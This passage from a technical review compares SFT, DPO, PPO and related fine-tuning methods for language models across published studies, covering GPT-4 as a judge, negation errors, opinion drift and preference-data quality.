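To check GPT-4 as a judge, Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from three models with PPO's best summaries. They then gave GPT-4 the same comparisons with two different prompts. The simple prompt was to choose the summary that better covered the important points, and the other added concision as a criterion.

| Summaries compared with PPO's best | GPT-4, simple wording | GPT-4, asked for concision | People |
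|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at a high sampling temperature | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO loses to PPO under the simple wording of the GPT-4 prompt and wins under the second wording, which was added because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The main results use the second wording.

The SFT row matters more for this comparison. People chose the SFT summary in 43% of 122 responses, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the data don't clearly show that PPO was better. GPT-4 chose the SFT summary 27% or 32% of the time. A study that relies on a model as judge can therefore show a much larger lead for preference optimization over SFT than human judgments do. People agreed with one another only 65% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO.

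Raters do not always favor longer answers. In *HelpSteer2*, where annotators rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating, compared with 0.20 in the original HelpSteer data. They argue that a reward model trained on preferences alone can mistake length for quality, because longer answers are more often the better ones.

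### Labels and scores against RLHF

Conditional fine-tuning has its best results on toxicity. With GPT-2 large, Quark reduced the average toxicity score to 0.196, compared with 0.218 for PPO. ALT, which writes the label in words, also beat PPO at reducing toxicity and matched it on Reddit summaries with about a fifth of the samples. Like PPO, Quark and ALT repeatedly sample new answers from the model being trained, so these results compare different ways of using a score on similar data.

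The results are different on fixed data. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, a loss for single answers marked as good or bad, and tested it against conditional SFT, DPO and other methods. They trained Pythia and Llama models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on public preference data, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. DPO matched or beat conditional SFT at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone. KTO matched or beat DPO without needing paired answers.

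Sampling probably explains the difference between the two sets of results. Quark and ALT draw new answers from the improved model in each round, which takes them past the limit that the Bayes formula sets on a single round of conditioning. The conditional SFT baseline in the KTO paper trained for one round, mostly on answers from other models.

SteerLM's result against RLHF is harder to interpret. Yi Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that people and automatic judges preferred its answers to those of many models trained with RLHF. Those were existing models built on different pretrained models, so the preference could be due to SteerLM or to better pretraining.

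### Edits against DPO

Yao and colleagues also used human edits as preference pairs for DPO, and report that SALT improved summaries more.

The earlier clinical example, in which a user changed "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", suggests why. DPO treats the whole draft as rejected. Both texts start with "patient", so DPO raises and lowers that word's log-probability equally, and the effects cancel. After that, the texts diverge, and DPO lowers the log-probability of "aspirin" in the draft with the same weight as "takes", even though the user kept "aspirin". SALT penalises only the words that changed. The doctors' real edits changed about 6% of tokens, so most of the text DPO penalises after the first change is text they kept.

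The evaluation also favors SALT. ROUGE, one of the paper's main metrics, measures overlap with the edited note, which SALT trains the model to reproduce word for word. DPO only trains it to prefer the edited note to the draft. The models were also small, all from the T5 family, and the edits came from users of one company's product.

In Misra and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, described earlier, neither SFT nor DPO consistently outperformed the other. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI performed worse than reinforcement learning on human labels.

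### Wrong steps in mathematics

In 2024, Amrith Setlur and colleagues compared SFT on correct solutions with preference training on wrong steps, using 7-billion-parameter models and synthetic mathematics problems. SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model gave modest gains. Adding correct solutions written by the fine-tuned model to the training data about doubled the sample efficiency of the synthetic problems. But as they added more of the model's own solutions, accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell. A solution can reach the right answer through a step that doesn't follow, and SFT on it teaches that step too.

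They then added wrong solutions, pairing a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same beginning. For 17 + 25, the shared beginning would be "7 + 5 = 12, write down the 2". The chosen continuation carries the 1, and the rejected one forgets it and writes "1 + 2 = 3". Because the beginning is identical in both, DPO learns only from the difference between the continuations. They report that this helped as much as using eight times as much synthetic data with only correct solutions.

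The pairs showed where the solutions failed, which the SFT baseline never received and which took extra sampling to find, so the fair conclusion is about the value of that information. Setlur and colleagues found it crucial that the negatives provide credit or blame for individual steps. Di and colleagues' 2026 results, described earlier, are consistent with this: DPO with ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected answers made all three of their models worse.

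### SFT, unlikelihood and DPO on the same questions

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest recent test of the three basic losses. After models had answered a plain question correctly, the researchers asked them the negated version, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of replies still gave the original answer, in this case "Madrid". Recent commercial models also made this mistake.

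They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14,951 pairs of plain and negated questions. The methods used different training signals, but each trained on the same questions for two epochs, with the same LoRA set-up and the same extra term that kept answers to plain questions unchanged.

- SFT trained on a replacement answer from another question of the same type, for example another capital.
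- Unlikelihood training only penalised the original answer and had no replacement.
- DPO had the replacement as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. It started from the untrained model, with no SFT stage before it.

They added their own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which resembles self-distillation. It takes the change that adding "not" to a question makes to the model's logits and enlarges it until some alternative leads the original answer by a set margin. For example, the plain question might give "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 7, while the negated question gives them 8 and 7.5. The changes are −2 and +0.5. The required margin equals the original lead of 3, so the method multiplies the changes by 2.4, which gives 5.2 for "Madrid" and 8.2 for "Paris". The model then trains to match the resulting distribution. The correction is larger when the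 model is more confident in its original answer.

The paper reports how often the answer changed and what share of the changed answers were of the right type (a city for a question about cities). The table shows their product, which is the share of questions that got a new answer of the right type. The other columns show how often the model gave its most common answer to questions of one type. The test questions came from the benchmark used in training and five others.

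| Training | Same benchmark: new answer of the right type | Same benchmark: share taken by the commonest answer | Other benchmarks: new answer of the right type | Other benchmarks: share taken by the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 9.1% | 45.4% | 20.0% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 53.9% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 15.5% |
| DPO | 42.8% | 26.4% | 52.2% | 16.3% |
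| ALiT | 96.4% | 13.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% |

After DPO, the model almost never repeated its original answer, but on the benchmark used in training 57% of its new answers were of the wrong type, and on the others 47% were. It gave fewer usable answers on that benchmark than it had before training. Unlikelihood training failed in the same way. After SFT, the model gave answers of the right type, but nearly the same one every time. When that answer was the one to avoid, the model changed its answer 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

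DPO probably failed because it kept pushing the two answers' probabilities apart for too long. The scale $\beta$ was 0.1, a common value for long answers. As calculated earlier, a pair's weight then falls to a fifth of its starting value only once the log-probabilities of the two answers have moved apart by 22. In a long answer, many tokens share that change, but "Madrid" may be a single token. If "Paris" starts with a probability of 0.001, it can contribute at most 6.9 by rising to 1. The other 15 must come from making "Madrid" more than three million times less likely. City names have similar representations, so lowering the probability of one that far can also lower the others, as happened to "No" when Razin and colleagues trained a model against "Never". Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

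SFT probably failed for a simpler reason. The replacements were drawn evenly from the available answers, so the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over perhaps dozens of cities. A model that always writes its most probable answer will then repeat whichever city is slightly more probable than the others. A developer could probably restore variety by sampling from the model's probabilities instead.

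Neither baseline was in its usual form, since unlikelihood training normally accompanies likelihood training on good examples and DPO normally follows SFT. The paper gives only one setting for each. Some of ALiT's figures are also inconsistent with each other. When Yoon and colleagues split the questions by whether the stock answer was the one to avoid, ALiT's rates of change were 40.2% and 67.1%, and no weighted average of those rates can equal its overall score of 85% or 97%. The contrast among the three standard losses doesn't depend on ALiT's figures.

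### When DPO and SFT are almost the same loss

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The main task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. DPO used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The table shows accuracy on 40,430 held-out pairs, from one run each.

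| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO | 90.05% |

The close finish follows from the algebra. Their DPO formula has no reference model, and the task has two labels. Let $m = \log p_w - \log p_l$ be the gap between the correct and the wrong label. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, $p_w = \sigma(m)$, and the losses are

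$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

DPO and SFT are identical at $\beta = 1$. At the 0.2 that Feng and Yang used, DPO keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already gets right. When the correct label has a probability of 99.3%, so $m = 5$, DPO's gradient with respect to $m$ is about eight times that of SFT. The rejected label adds no information, because with only two labels, the correct one determines the wrong one.

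The best DPO run beat SFT by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 pairs. In the search for DPO settings, the setting finally chosen reached only 89.75% from the same SFT checkpoint, which is below SFT's own score. That run and the best run may have had different lengths, but the 0.3-point gap between them makes a 0.18-point lead hard to trust. The paper reports a search over DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ but no similar search for SFT. With LoRA instead of full training, DPO raised the score more, from 87.70% to 88.48%, but SFT on all the weights beat both.

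The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen responses and the model's lines as the rejected ones. DPO raised chrF, a measure of character overlap with the original, by at most 0.28 points. Scores for one SFT model varied by about as much between random seeds. There were at most 131 poems to train on, so the experiment could not have shown much about whether DPO helps.

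### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In production, DPO or PPO usually follows SFT, so a developer may care more about what each stage changes than about which is better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express on topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO uses no reference model. It compares the per-token probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers and requires a fixed margin between them. At many points in training, the models answered 550 questions, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

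SFT quickly shifted the answers toward those in its training data. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 0.38, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, instead raised the supporting share by 0.15.

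Most changes from preference optimization were smaller. The table shows how much the neutral share changed when training continued on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift. That understates the shift on climate change, where SimPO also raised the supporting share by 0.27, more than Alpaca had done on immigration. Their broader point is more convincing. They found that the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data rarely differ in opinion. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, so they contain little that could change a model's opinions.

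The test of that explanation used 9,453 generated pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supporting answer was the chosen one, DPO raised the share of supporting answers on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When the opposing answer was chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO moved the model further when its KL penalty was weaker. So preference optimization can change what SFT established, if the pairs differ in the relevant respect and the method lets the model change enough.

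The order of the stages limits the conclusion that SFT dominates. SFT was applied first, to base models with no settled way of answering, and the first stage has the most to change. Bhatia and colleagues note that a 2026 blog post by Josh Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, found the same dominance for safety.

### Whose answers, and how good

Much of the apparent difference between methods comes from the data. Zhao and colleagues complain in their survey that comparisons tend to focus on the form of the loss and neglect which behaviour the training text can introduce. If a study trains SFT on answers from a stronger model and DPO on pairs sampled from the student, or the reverse, the result mainly reflects differences in the data.

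The quality of the pairs matters as much as their source. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as a reward model on four datasets, with the same settings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the results were:

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% |
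| Open Assistant | 79.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, while HH-RLHF has about 170,000. This evidence comes from reward models, but DPO learns an implicit reward from the same kind of comparison, so poor pairs should hurt it in much the same way. Rafailov et al., Ethayarajh et al. and Bhatia et al. all used HH-RLHF, so their tests may understate what preference optimization can do with carefully rated pairs. The same caution applies to conditional SFT, which needs good labels just as much.

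### Measured support by type of signal

The table shows which method has supporting evidence for each kind of signal a developer might have. The strength in the last column covers only comparisons with preference optimization or reinforcement learning, not gains over plain SFT.

| Signal available | Method with measured support | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO, after SFT | People preferred its summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons, and SFT on the chosen answers gained little (Rafailov and colleagues) | Fairly strong for models of 2023, weak when the two answers differ only in style |
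| A score or label for each answer | Conditional fine-tuning with repeated sampling; KTO on fixed data | Quark and ALT beat PPO on toxicity; conditional SFT fell behind DPO on fixed data from 13 billion parameters up | Moderate for toxicity, and against conditional SFT elsewhere |
| Human edits | SALT, or SFT and DPO together | SALT beat DPO on human edits (Yao and colleagues); the combined loss did best on summaries with simulated users | Limited, with one study for each |
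| Wrong solutions with the faulty step located | DPO on continuations from a shared beginning | Worth about eight times the data with correct solutions alone (Setlur and colleagues) | Moderate, for 7-billion-parameter models in mathematics |
| Critiques | None tested directly against DPO | Critique fine-tuning roughly tied with reinforcement learning on average and trailed it on AIME; a critique in the teacher's prompt beat GRPO on 30 problems | Weak |
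| Only good answers | Plain SFT | DPO on pairs made from the same labels added 0.2 to 0.8 points (Feng and Yang) | Moderate for classification, tested on one very small model |
| An answer to avoid, with no ideal replacement | ALiT, or SFT on varied replacements | DPO and unlikelihood alone gave answers of the wrong type about half the time (Yoon and colleagues) | Limited, with one model and one setting for each method |
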